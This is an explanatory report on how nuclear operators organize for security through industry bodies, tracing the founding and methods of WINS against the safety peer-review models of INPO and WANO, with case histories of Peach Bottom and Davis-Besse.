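# The World Institute for Nuclear Security and what industry bodies can do for security

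## Who is responsible for nuclear security, and why operators might organize themselves

The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), founded in 2008, is a non-governmental membership organization in Vienna for people who protect nuclear and other radioactive material. WINS says it shares good security practice and promotes professional certification for those responsible for security. It is an industry body, meaning an organization through which firms in one industry set, share or check their own practice. Nuclear operators already had two such bodies for preventing accidents, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in the United States and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) internationally, and chemical makers have one too. An industry body amounts to self-regulation only if it also checks its members and can penalize them. How far a body can move toward self-regulation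 in security depends a good deal on what states and operators already do and what they are willing to tell each other.

### Safety and security

Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their consequences. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to deliberate acts. *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2023), a factsheet from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists theft, sabotage, unauthorized access and illegal transfer among these acts. Safety and security are both meant to protect people, property and the environment from radiation.

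The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where an earthquake and tsunami left reactors without cooling, was a failure of safety. According to two advisory groups writing for the IAEA (2023), it reinforced the case for re-examining the whole safety regime. The standard example of a security failure is a smaller incident in 2014, when an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium. According to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, investigators never identified the culprit. They did discover that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left Belgium to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules that forbid anyone to work alone in sensitive places.

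The same fence, door or computer often serves both safety and security, and the two purposes can conflict. For example, an exit that lets staff out quickly in a fire can also let an intruder in. *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), calls for an integrated design in which neither set of measures compromises the other. It also says the two fields differ on communication, because openness promotes safety while security needs some confidentiality. That difference explains much of why an industry body for security is hard to build.

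### Who does what

Security at a nuclear site starts with the state. Under the IAEA's (2021) guidance on threat assessment, intelligence services, police, the armed forces, the nuclear regulator and other agencies pool what they know about people who might attack a site or steal from it, and discard the reports they do not find credible. They use the rest to describe the plausible adversaries, including their numbers, organization, weapons, tools and computer skills, and whether they have help from inside. The state can then write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. The idea is fairly recent as an international norm. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), dates its addition to the IAEA's main recommendations to the 1999 revision.

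States keep these documents secret because an attacker could use them to work out which threats a site is not required to defeat. A public proposal from NTI gives some idea of their contents. For power plants and the most sensitive nuclear material, NTI recommends that every state assume at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-trained and well-armed outsiders working in more than one team, collusion between the insider and the outsiders, and newer methods such as drones and computer intrusion.

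Which threats operators must protect against is partly a policy choice. The IAEA guidance allows states to weigh caution against cost, and it gives operators a chance to comment on the expense. The state must plan for the remaining threats, with operators in a supporting role.

The regulator licenses the site and inspects it. Under what the guidance calls a performance-based approach, the regulator gives the design basis threat to the operator (the organization licensed to run the site, or licensee). The operator then writes attack scenarios for its own buildings and plans the guards, barriers, alarms and computer defenses needed to stop them. Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator turns a general description of the threat into specific requirements, and the operator complies with them. States may combine the two. Under either approach, the operator is responsible for guarding the site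 day to day.

A security design that looks adequate on paper may still fail against people trying to get through it. Force-on-force exercises test this directly by having a mock attack team try to defeat a site's guards and barriers, but they are expensive and can embarrass the operator. Decker and Rauhut's *Nuclear Energy* (2016) is a Stimson Center report that draws on more than 150 confidential interviews. It cites a Harvard study that found few countries running realistic tests against determined adversaries.

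That leaves the IAEA, whose members are states. Its central recommendations on nuclear security, INFCIRC/225, were last revised in 2011 and are now being revised again. None of the IAEA's security guidance, including these recommendations, is binding by itself. The word "should" in the guidance indicates an international consensus that states ought to take the measure described or an equivalent one. Decker and Rauhut point out that nobody can enforce the guidance until a state writes it into law, and that the state must then enforce that law. They also note that the IAEA publishes safety "standards" but avoids that word in its security series.

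INFCIRC/225 is not binding, but NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025) reports that states treat it as more authoritative than its companion documents. It also reports that INFCIRC/225 appears in some national regulations and in agreements between two or three countries, where it can acquire legal force. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a treaty and does bind its parties, but its requirements are general. For instance, under it a state must base protection on its current evaluation of the threat, but the state makes that evaluation itself.

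As a result, protection is uneven, and outsiders can hardly judge it. States have no general duty to follow the recommended standards or to share security information with one another. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, argues that the secrecy allows weak links to persist as targets. The IAEA sends security reviewers only to states that invite them. It also hears little from the operators that do the guarding, whose views reach its drafting committees through governments. Decker and Rauhut found that many governments had no system for collecting those views. An organization of operators could plausibly help by passing practical knowledge from one site to another without waiting for states to agree.

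### Shared fate and free riders

The usual explanation for why operators, some of them competitors, would pay for an industry body is that one operator's failure can harm them all. In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Means To Promote Nonproliferation*, a study from a US government laboratory, Hund and Elkhamri (2005) argue that one badly behaved company reflects on its entire industry. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, nuclear operators around the world concluded that it had affected every plant, including plants of quite different design. The Fukushima accident led governments to reconsider nuclear power in countries with no connection to the Japanese operator.

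Insurance can also give operators a financial reason to care how other plants perform. US operators cover much of their property risk through a mutual insurer, a company that its policyholders own, so a substandard plant raises the financial exposure of all the others.

Shared fate gives the industry a reason to act, but it does not give each firm a strong enough one. In an invented example, one of an industry's hundred operators could spend $1 million a year on an upgrade that cuts its yearly chance of a successful attack by one in ten thousand. An attack would cost that operator $5 billion, and would cost each of the other 99 operators $100 million in lost output and new rules. The upgrade saves the operator an expected $500,000 a year, which is less than it costs, and saves the other 99 a further $990,000 between them. The total saving exceeds the cost of the upgrade, but the operator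 would lose money by buying it alone.

An industry body could close that gap by getting every operator to make such purchases. But the same problem then arises with membership, because an operator that stays out saves the dues and the cost of the upgrades and still benefits from the better reputation that members paid for. This is the free-rider problem. Members can free-ride too, by joining to use the logo and changing nothing at their sites.

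The real incentives are probably weaker than the invented ones. Liability treaties make an operator pay for damage to others whether or not it was at fault, but only up to a limit, and Decker and Rauhut describe those limits as a fraction of what a large accident could cost. They cite a Japanese survey that put the cost of Fukushima at up to $250 billion. Insurance premiums do not make up for the weak incentive, because they are too small a part of operating costs to get much attention from a board of directors. Insurers also told Decker and Rauhut that when one insurer refuses to cover a poor plant, a less cautious competitor takes the business.

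Some industries have overcome free riding by making it unprofitable to stay outside a shared scheme. Hund and Elkhamri describe how the diamond trade, afraid that diamonds would become as unpopular as fur, adopted a certification scheme in 2002 to keep rebel armies' stones off the market. Governments agreed to block shipments without a certificate, and participants soon accounted for about 99.8 percent of the world's rough diamonds, so a dealer who stayed out could sell only on the black market. This approach would not work for electricity, because customers cannot tell whether their power comes from a well-guarded plant. Nuclear operators need another reason to join, such as an insurance condition or a regulator's requirement.

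Firms may also join an industry body to avoid outside oversight. In the chemical industry's case, Hund and Elkhamri count heading off threatened regulation and deflecting monitoring and enforcement among the benefits to members. A firm that joins for those reasons wants the program to look convincing but may have little interest in having it find faults. In the fertilizer and cement cases, smaller firms had reason to hesitate because they stood to lose independence while having little say in the group's decisions.

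Operators' fates may also be less closely linked in security than in safety. No attack on a nuclear site has damaged the industry as Chernobyl did. In 2007 intruders, reportedly with inside help, attacked a South African research facility that holds highly enriched uranium, a material usable in bombs. Decker and Rauhut class the attack as an event without high consequences, and an operator on another continent could read about it and carry on as before. The shared-fate argument for security therefore depends on an event that has not happened yet, which makes it harder to persuade a finance director, though the argument is not necessarily wrong.

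### Why security is harder to share

Safety bodies work largely by sharing reports of problems. When one plant finds a faulty valve, it tells the others, and they check theirs. Publicizing a valve's weakness doesn't make it fail more often, but a gap in a guard schedule becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it. The details that would most help another operator are often the ones that would most help an attacker. Decker and Rauhut found that industry associations which readily exchanged safety information often considered security information too sensitive, or outside their job altogether. When Hund asked WANO's managing director in 2005 about extending the organization's work from safety to security, he said it would be a stretch.

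The adversary also adapts. Fixing a valve solves that problem, but blocking one route may only send an attacker to another route or site. The IAEA guidance warns that a system designed only for the threats known today might fail against later ones, and it asks states to consider capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Drones are a recent example. NTI lists attempted drone attacks on nuclear facilities in Ukraine, France and the Middle East, and describes drones as cheap, easy to get and able to bypass traditional barriers. Guidance on good security practice can therefore become outdated sooner than a manual on pumps.

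Data on security are also scarce. Reactors regularly have minor faults and unplanned shutdowns, which an industry body can count and compare. Attacks are rare, and a site could go a year without one either because its guards are excellent or because nobody tried. Decker and Rauhut write that operators struggle to show any return on security spending, so security is undervalued. An industry body has the same difficulty showing that its own work is worthwhile.

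Some of the work is also not the operators' to share. A power company cannot run informants or intercept a terrorist group's messages, and in many countries it depends on police or soldiers to defeat a serious assault. The agencies that do these things have their own secrets and answer to governments, so an association of operators cannot inspect them or criticize them with much effect.

These obstacles affect some parts of security more than others. Nearly every case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known has involved an insider, according to NTI, and much of the defense against insiders depends on how a site vets and supervises people and how it treats an employee who reports something odd. Sites can discuss these practices without exchanging floor plans. This is roughly the area WINS works in. WINS says that it never acquires, stores or shares sensitive information about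 its members, and that members decide how much to disclose. That rule also limits what WINS can know about the state of any particular site.

### From advice to penalties

Industry bodies differ most in the power their members have given them. Hund and Elkhamri place the options on a line from a code of conduct, which is easy to adopt, to procedures with reporting, audits and certification that a third party verifies. They suggest that an industry could start with a code of conduct and move along the line from there. For security bodies, it helps to mark four points on this line.

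The mildest option is for an industry body to share advice through guides and workshops, which members can use or ignore. A somewhat more ambitious body certifies people by testing whether a security manager knows the subject. This needs no access to secrets, but a certificate is little evidence of how well the holder's site is fenced or staffed. Inspecting sites is a much larger step, because the inspectors see real weaknesses and somebody has to decide who may read their report. The last step is to penalize members that do badly, by expelling them, raising their insurance costs or revealing their poor performance to their peers. Expulsion is a penalty only if members value belonging. WINS, for example, can exclude a member that breaches its code of conduct, but the code covers honesty and the handling of information and sets no standard for how well a member guards its material.

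More power does not guarantee more security. A strict body that few operators join may achieve less than a mild one that reaches everybody, and inspectors who tell only the operator what they found may change nothing. Six questions bring out these differences from case to case:

- **Who must join?** Where membership is voluntary, the operators most in need of help may be the ones that stay away.
- **Who inspects?** It may be colleagues from other sites, hired auditors, state officials or nobody. Colleagues know the work best, and they may also expect a return visit.
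- **Who sees the result?** A report that stays with the operator protects secrets and puts little pressure on anyone. Showing it to other members, an insurer, the regulator or the public adds pressure and also adds risk.
- **What follows a bad result?** This covers everything from a private conversation to the loss of insurance or of a license.
- **Who pays?** Members can starve a body that criticizes them. Governments and foundations can lose interest.
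- **What evidence shows an effect?** Counts of members, workshops and certificates measure activity. Results from exercises and repeated inspections come closer to measuring security, and operators and governments rarely publish them.

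## INPO and WANO: how operators police reactor safety

INPO is a non-profit corporation in Atlanta through which US nuclear operators inspect and grade one another's plants. It can also penalize its members, which makes it a form of self-regulation. The operators set it up in 1979, after an accident at one plant.

In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, writes in his slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that human error, equipment and design all played a part, and counts 100 new plants canceled afterward. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. It found that operators at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had recovered from a similar stuck valve in 1977, but that nobody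 had passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

Accounts differ on how much the Kemeny Commission contributed to INPO's creation. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported in 2010 that the industry formed INPO on the commission's recommendation. INPO describes the commission as one influence on the industry's decision. Wallace says industry leaders acted in less than six months, which would be before the commission reported in October.

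INPO wrote a chapter about its own work for *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, a May 2026 report by the federal regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members. Their chief executives make up the board and elect INPO's head, so INPO grades the plants of the people who oversee it. Wallace writes that some members challenged its authority in the first five years, and that senior executives responded with a review that made it stronger.

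NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO compares the plant with "standards of excellence", which often go further than the rules and cover matters such as leadership and the conduct of the company's head office.

### From the plant visit to the chief executives' meeting

An evaluation starts from written performance objectives, which INPO and WANO publish jointly and members help to draft. They cover 15 areas of a plant's work. INPO can add to them after a serious event, or a run of smaller ones, by issuing a report with recommendations that every member must act on. Its evaluators later check whether members have done so.

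Between visits, plants send INPO operating data every month. An INPO employee who follows about six stations looks for early signs of decline. Twice a quarter, station managers receive a summary of how INPO sees their station.

A team visits each plant roughly every two years. Full reviews, which INPO carries out under WANO's program, have usually involved 18 to 25 people. A core team of four makes a smaller visit midway between full reviews, and INPO enlarges that team if the plant is doing badly. The teams combine INPO's permanent staff, utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and working engineers and operators who join for a single visit. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of these single-visit peers in 2025. Full reviews take weeks, and *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) gives a typical length of three weeks for IAEA missions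 of similar structure.

Evaluators mostly watch people do their jobs. They put control room crews through simulated emergencies and, where they can, attend refueling shutdowns, startups and fire drills. Their evaluations cover operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training, emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety. They also judge how well managers lead and whether staff put safety first.

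The team then turns its observations into findings. In field notes from a 1985 evaluation of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for example, the evaluator first wrote down the objective that managers should monitor the plant's work to improve it. He then recorded the finding that managers and supervisors took too little part in day-to-day monitoring and coaching. He recommended that they watch operations and maintenance often and follow up on the problems they saw.

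At an exit meeting, the team presents its results to the utility's chief executive. The plant receives an overall score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). INPO staff often add concerns they cannot fully document, such as a sense that standards are slipping, so that the company can act before performance suffers.

The chief executives also meet several times a year, and Claims Journal reported that attendance is mandatory at the meeting on plant evaluations. Executives whose plants have done badly must explain to the others what went wrong and what they are doing about it. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors and was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

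INPO also monitors plants with poor results more closely. Plants in the lightest category of monitoring have only routine contact with INPO, while those in the heaviest need a recovery plan with outside help. INPO's Jeff Place said in an interview that just under 70 percent of stations were in the lightest category and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030 (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*). If a member will not respond, INPO's head takes the matter to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership.

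### Insurance, training and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a reactor. Much of its influence comes from organizations that can impose costs of their own.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is the mutual insurer that covers much of the operators' property risk. Utilities that belong to both INPO and NEIL have instructed INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could make a plant harder to insure. INPO confirms that its evaluations affect members' insurance rates, and Wallace adds that they affect coverage. In the 1980s, NEIL made access to the reports a condition of insurance for at least one utility. A company outside INPO would have had no reports to provide, so a condition like this makes membership hard to avoid.

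Place told Gallier that accrediting training programs is the only thing INPO does that is directly tied to NRC regulation. Federal rules set requirements for training plant staff, and the NRC accepts accreditation through INPO as a way of meeting them. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit each program. Five members sit at a time, and at least three of them come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board renews accreditation every six years and can put a weak program on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

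The NRC also uses some of INPO's operating data, and its staff may observe an evaluation if the utility agrees. Members can speak frankly to INPO about sloppy work, but if INPO finds that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the utility to report the violation. If the utility does not, INPO has committed to making sure that the NRC finds out.

The best-known explanation of why the system works is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. The title refers to the operators' belief after Three Mile Island that an accident at the worst plant could put them all out of business. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which an industry develops a shared idea of responsible conduct and members press one another to live up to it. He emphasizes the closed meeting where INPO's president shows the ratings of each plant by name, because chief executives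 dislike looking bad in front of people they respect. In his account, INPO relies on the NRC's power to close a plant as well as on peer pressure.

### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

The managers of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom, resisted that pressure for more than two years. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board in January 1988. The company's president sent the letter to the NRC with his own reply (Austin 1988), and both are now in the NRC's public files.

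In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the company's two top executives that supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct poor work, and that plant managers feared being overruled by their superiors if they enforced higher standards. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that he followed up with another letter.

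More warnings followed in 1986. A small INPO team checked on progress in April. Pate also met the two executives privately after operators mishandled control rods, the devices that regulate a reactor's power. Similar errors had happened at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on them. INPO evaluated the plant again in October and raised its score to 4.

In June 1986 the regulator, the NRC, also criticized the plant staff's complacency and proposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of errors by licensed operators. The head of the NRC's staff wrote to the chief executive, and that November the NRC's chairman met him privately.

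The information that finally closed Peach Bottom came from six General Electric engineers rather than from INPO or NRC inspections. The company had hired them late in 1986 to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. They reported the operators' conduct to the company's management and, when that did no good, to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had given its first clear warning 27 months earlier.

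Under the order, neither reactor could run again until the company had a plan that satisfied the NRC. The dispute also became public. That September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's executives, and an NRC spokesman told the Los Angeles Times it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. According to the NRC, Pennsylvania, Maryland and members of the public could all comment on the restart plan.

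INPO also gained from the shutdown. Until then, Pate had given his warnings to the executives whose leadership he was criticizing. He first briefed a committee of the board in August 1987, five months after the shutdown order and at the committee's request. He told it that the company's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last.

The company still resisted. Its managers told the NRC that the problems were mainly at the plant, not at headquarters. INPO gave the plant another 5 in September. When INPO's teams presented their results in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when he had just reorganized. In December the chief operating officer at first refused to let INPO read the company's own interviews with staff. Pate insisted, and an INPO manager went to headquarters to read them. Witnesses described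 operators playing video games and having rubber band fights in the control room, and one reported a time when everyone in the room was asleep.

In his letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. In his reply, Austin accepted full responsibility on behalf of senior management but claimed that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on February 3, 1988, five days after writing his reply, according to TMIA (2019), a campaign group that monitors Three Mile Island. The NRC noted that the company then had to answer INPO's findings in its restart plan.

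INPO had understood the problem early, but its private pressure didn't make the company fix it, and the October 1986 score rose a few months before the shutdown. Insurance does not seem to have helped either. Philadelphia Electric had agreed in November 1984 to let its insurer, NEIL, see every evaluation report, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by NEIL.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

Inspectors can press a company only about problems they have noticed. According to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down in February 2002 to refuel and to inspect the nozzles that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid in this type of reactor, had leaked through cracks in the nozzles, and the acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid. The hole measured about four by five inches and was six inches deep, down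 to the stainless steel liner, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

The GAO, the congressional audit office, called the corrosion at Davis-Besse the most serious safety issue at a US commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown for the inspection. An NRC team found that evidence of corrosion dated back to at least 1998. Boric acid and fine rust particles had clogged filters, and acid deposits had built up on cooling equipment and the reactor lid, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure.

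An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. According to *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the task force found that the owner had paid too little attention to safety issues and that the NRC had failed to put together information it already had. The NRC, the owner and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. Acid had damaged reactor lids in two earlier cases, both in 1987. The task force made 51 recommendations, according to an NRC fact sheet.

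The criticism of the industry is especially relevant to INPO, which operators had created to spread lessons from one plant to the others. If INPO visited Davis-Besse about as often as it visits plants now, its teams were there once or twice while the signs were visible. They may have missed them because colleagues share each other's habits. Wahlström and colleagues point out that peer reviewers usually rely on their own experience instead of an explicit model of what makes a plant safe. This experience helps them spot real problems, but reviewers used to seeing harmless acid deposits at their own plant may overlook dangerous ones.

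INPO responded in 2003 with a program of special visits to look for leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems. These visits were more technical than ordinary evaluations, and INPO later extended them to other kinds of deterioration in a plant's metal parts.

### Better plants, but no comparison group

US reactors have improved a great deal since 1980. Two common measures are the capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year, and the number of automatic scrams, which are emergency shutdowns that the plant's protection systems trigger. Wallace gives these figures for a typical plant:

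| Measure | 1980s | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63 percent | 91 percent |
| Automatic scrams per year | 7 | 0 |
| Radiation exposure | Within legal limits | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

The gains have lasted. INPO reports that the median for a closely related measure of availability was above 93 percent at the end of 2024. It also reports that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and it traced many of them to equipment such as feedwater systems and main transformers.

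It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every US operator has been a member from the start, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, and where utilities began to compete, they had more reason to keep their plants running. Place himself gives most of the credit to the utilities' staff and the rest to INPO, NEIL and other industry organizations.

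Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. Fewer scrams mean that safety equipment has to work less often, but Davis-Besse could generate electricity while acid ate through its reactor lid. INPO now counts "consequential events", which it treats as precursors of worse ones, and aims to halve them over ten years. In its January 2025 chapter, INPO described this goal as "proving to be challenging". A year later, Place said that the industry had beaten every annual target. Outsiders can't easily tell which description is more accurate, because INPO does not publish results for individual plants.

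The more direct evidence for INPO's influence comes from inside the companies. In 2017 and 2018, for example, INPO made more than 20 visits to plants where operators were making basic errors, and it says performance improved afterward. Such accounts are plausible, but INPO chose the plants because they were doing badly, and some would probably have improved anyway.

### The argument over secrecy

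INPO defends confidentiality by arguing that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust INPO to keep what they say private and use it constructively. Wahlström and colleagues offer some support from international practice. Governments arrange the IAEA's reviews of plants, and the results often become public, which tends to make the reports diplomatic. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, which the researchers think allows more open discussion and more learning.

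The objection to this secrecy is that people who live near a reactor bear some of the risk but cannot see what the inspectors found. Secrecy can also spread from INPO to the government. In *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991), the GAO, Congress's auditor, found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC had issued no notice of a potential safety problem because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC's notices are public and INPO's are not, so the public may not have learned of problems that operators knew about.

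A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for some of INPO's reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records with certain exceptions. Cowen's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* explains that INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request, and the group went to court. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in April 1991, but the full court set that judgment aside and took up the case itself, according to the court's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991).

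In August 1992 the full court ruled that the government may withhold commercial information if a company supplied it voluntarily and would not customarily release it to the public, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary in the law reporter ELR. INPO's reports met both conditions, so the NRC could withhold them. The ruling also gave INPO a reason to keep its cooperation with the NRC voluntary.

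Peach Bottom weakens the case for confidentiality. Three years of private warnings had not changed the company's leadership, but its president left within weeks after INPO's letter went to the regulator. The plant had by then been closed for ten months, so the letter was hardly the only cause. Still, INPO wanted the NRC, NEIL and the plant's other owners to read it. A possible compromise is to keep the interviews private and release the overall scores, though publishing them might make executives dispute their scores more.

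### WANO: the same method across borders

The Chernobyl accident in 1986 led the world's nuclear operators to form a safety body, as Three Mile Island had led American operators to form INPO. They founded WANO in 1989 so that plants on both sides of the Cold War could learn from each other's mistakes. WANO works through regional centers in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, and has an office in London. INPO runs the Atlanta center, whose members include the American utilities and operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates and China.

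WANO adopted the practice of peer review from INPO and began its own reviews in 1991. For the first two decades, plants could choose whether to request one. WANO treated the plant's manager as the customer, kept the results confidential and left the plant to make its own improvements. By early 2000, half of the world's nuclear power plants had hosted a review, according to Wahlström and colleagues, who also found that many staff at host plants saw the review as just another burden.

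A badly run plant can decline an optional review. After Fukushima, WANO's members made the reviews a regular obligation. WANO says it has moved toward a review every four years, with a follow-up after two. It also reviews companies' head offices to see how decisions there affect safety at the plants. This addresses the problem INPO had encountered at Peach Bottom, where managers at headquarters blamed the plant.

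WANO has less support than INPO when a member ignores a review. In the United States, a single regulator can close any plant, a single mutual insurer covers most of the owners, and INPO's 22 members are few enough for their chief executives to meet around one table. WANO's members answer to dozens of governments, and some of their regulators are much weaker than the NRC. They also buy insurance in different markets, so no single insurer can press them all. The chief executive of a state-owned company may care more about his ministry's opinion than a foreign competitor's.

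A review can still have large effects if the owner chooses to act on it. Wahlström and colleagues recount that Ontario Hydro in Canada commissioned a review of all its nuclear plants in the 1990s and then shut several of them for extended periods. The company made that decision itself. The foreign members of WANO's Atlanta center also voluntarily follow INPO's system of monitoring weaker plants more closely.

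International politics also hampers WANO's work. INPO says that increasingly complex US export controls have reduced what it can share with WANO. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, several utilities left WANO's Moscow center for the one in Paris, which then had many more plants to look after. Place said that INPO had staff helping the Paris center and another employee assigned to a new center in Shanghai. WANO has kept plants in mutually hostile countries within one organization, but it relies heavily on INPO's money and staff for some of its work.

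### The six questions

| Question | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | No law requires membership, but every US operator belongs, and insurance makes it hard to stay out. | Membership is voluntary and nearly universal among operators of nuclear power plants. |
| Who inspects? | INPO staff, employees on loan and peers from other utilities. | Peers from other operators, working through the regional centers. |
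| Who sees the result? | The plant, its chief executive and NEIL. Other chief executives learn the ratings. The public does not. | The host plant. Other members receive general lessons. |
| What follows a bad result? | Closer monitoring, pressure from peers, calls to the board, higher insurance costs and possibly suspension. | A follow-up visit and pressure from other members, with no common insurer or regulator behind it. |
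| Who pays? | Members, through dues based on their sites and reactors. The yearly budget is about $110 million, or $5 million per member on average. | Members. |
| What evidence shows an effect? | Large gains in reliability since 1980, though other causes contributed and there is no comparison group. | Mostly counts of reviews. |

Neither body fills the gap in security. INPO's listed review areas do not include guards, barriers or protection against insiders, and the performance objectives it shares with WANO serve safety and reliability. Some of their work does overlap with security. A plant that handles fires and emergencies well is better prepared for sabotage, and INPO's online training includes a course for workers who need unescorted access to a plant. In 2024 INPO also issued a standard on resilience to external threats, though its example is extreme weather. INPO writes that after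 the September 11 attacks, the industry reaffirmed its existing mission and methods.

There are good reasons for leaving security out. INPO depends on sharing one plant's failures with others, and few operators would want 20 visitors from other companies recording the weak points in their defenses. The NRC already inspects security at US plants, and adding security to INPO's work could also make staff less open about safety. When WINS later took up security, it adopted INPO's belief in learning from peers but not its inspections or scores.

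## How WINS was founded and what it does

Unlike INPO and WANO, which operators started after an accident frightened them, WINS began with a conference speech. A charity, a professional society and a government department then turned the idea into an organization.

### From a speech to an institute

In 2005, Charles Curtis, the president of NTI, spoke to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management (INMM), a society for people who guard nuclear material and keep track of it. As he recalled in *NTI President Charles B. Curtis speaks at the 50th Annual meeting* (Curtis, 2009), he argued that governments had launched several programs to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, but nobody had a formal plan to identify the world's best security practices or put them to use at every site that held such material. He thought regulators could not do this efficiently and that the profession could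 do it voluntarily. He asked INMM to help build an international body for this purpose.

The planning took three years. A committee of INMM fellows made the first recommendations, and a coordinating committee from INMM, NTI and the US Department of Energy turned them into a business plan in consultation with the IAEA. The planners also ran a pilot program in Norway and workshops in Baden and Prague, partly to find out whether security staff from different countries could have useful discussions without revealing secrets, and Curtis reported that they could.

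One of the planners was Roger Howsley, who had been security director of British Nuclear Fuels and had co-chaired the police force that guards Britain's civil nuclear sites. He told World Nuclear News (*WINS for security cooperation*, 2008) that security professionals shared a strong interest in cooperating before a disaster rather than after one. Security staff everywhere protected much the same materials and buildings, he said, and had the same main task of keeping people out. But they had fewer chances than safety staff to train or share experience.

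Sam Nunn, a former US senator and NTI's co-chairman, announced WINS on September 29, 2008, at the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna. According to NTI's *WINS is Launched in Vienna*, NTI committed $3 million, with support from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, and the Department of Energy promised to match it. Norway gave an initial $100,000 so that security staff from developing countries could take part. In *World Institute for Nuclear Security Launch*, US energy secretary Bodman (2008) urged other countries and the private sector to contribute too. Howsley became WINS's first executive director.

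Nunn hoped that every institution responsible for nuclear or radioactive material would eventually join, arguing that a security failure at one could harm them all. Arnaudo's *New Global Nuclear Security Institute Formed* reports that he said the world could not afford a "security Chernobyl". About a year later, in *US-Japan Workshop on Nuclear Energy*, Curtis made a similar argument in commercial terms. He said that after a terrorist attack on any nuclear site, governments would impose security measures that might make normal operation impossible, and public alarm could halt the growth of nuclear power for a generation.

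It made sense for the founders to act early rather than wait for a theft of bomb material to expose weak security. But acting early also left them with little leverage, because operators in 2008 had had no recent scare like Three Mile Island. That is probably one reason WINS offered operators a free forum that would review a site only at the site's request, which was much easier to accept than INPO's grades.

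### From workshop to maturity scale

WINS opened its Vienna office in January 2009 and admitted its first members that spring. It also settled on a working method in its first year, according to *The Journey So Far*, its review of its first six years.

WINS's method starts with a workshop on a single topic, such as insider threats or security exercises. In the early years, most attendees paid their own way. WINS hires professional facilitators and has used electronic voting and actors to get people talking. In July 2013, for example, it put on a play for delegates to an IAEA conference. The play was about the need for safety and security teams to work together, with scenes in a control room, a boardroom and a minister's meeting.

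WINS then drafts a guide from the discussion, publishes it on its website and revises it as members comment. It held its first workshop in Cumbria, in northern England, in May 2009 and published its first guide that September. By the end of 2014 it had 33 guides, some in up to ten languages, and in 2024 it finished updating the whole series.

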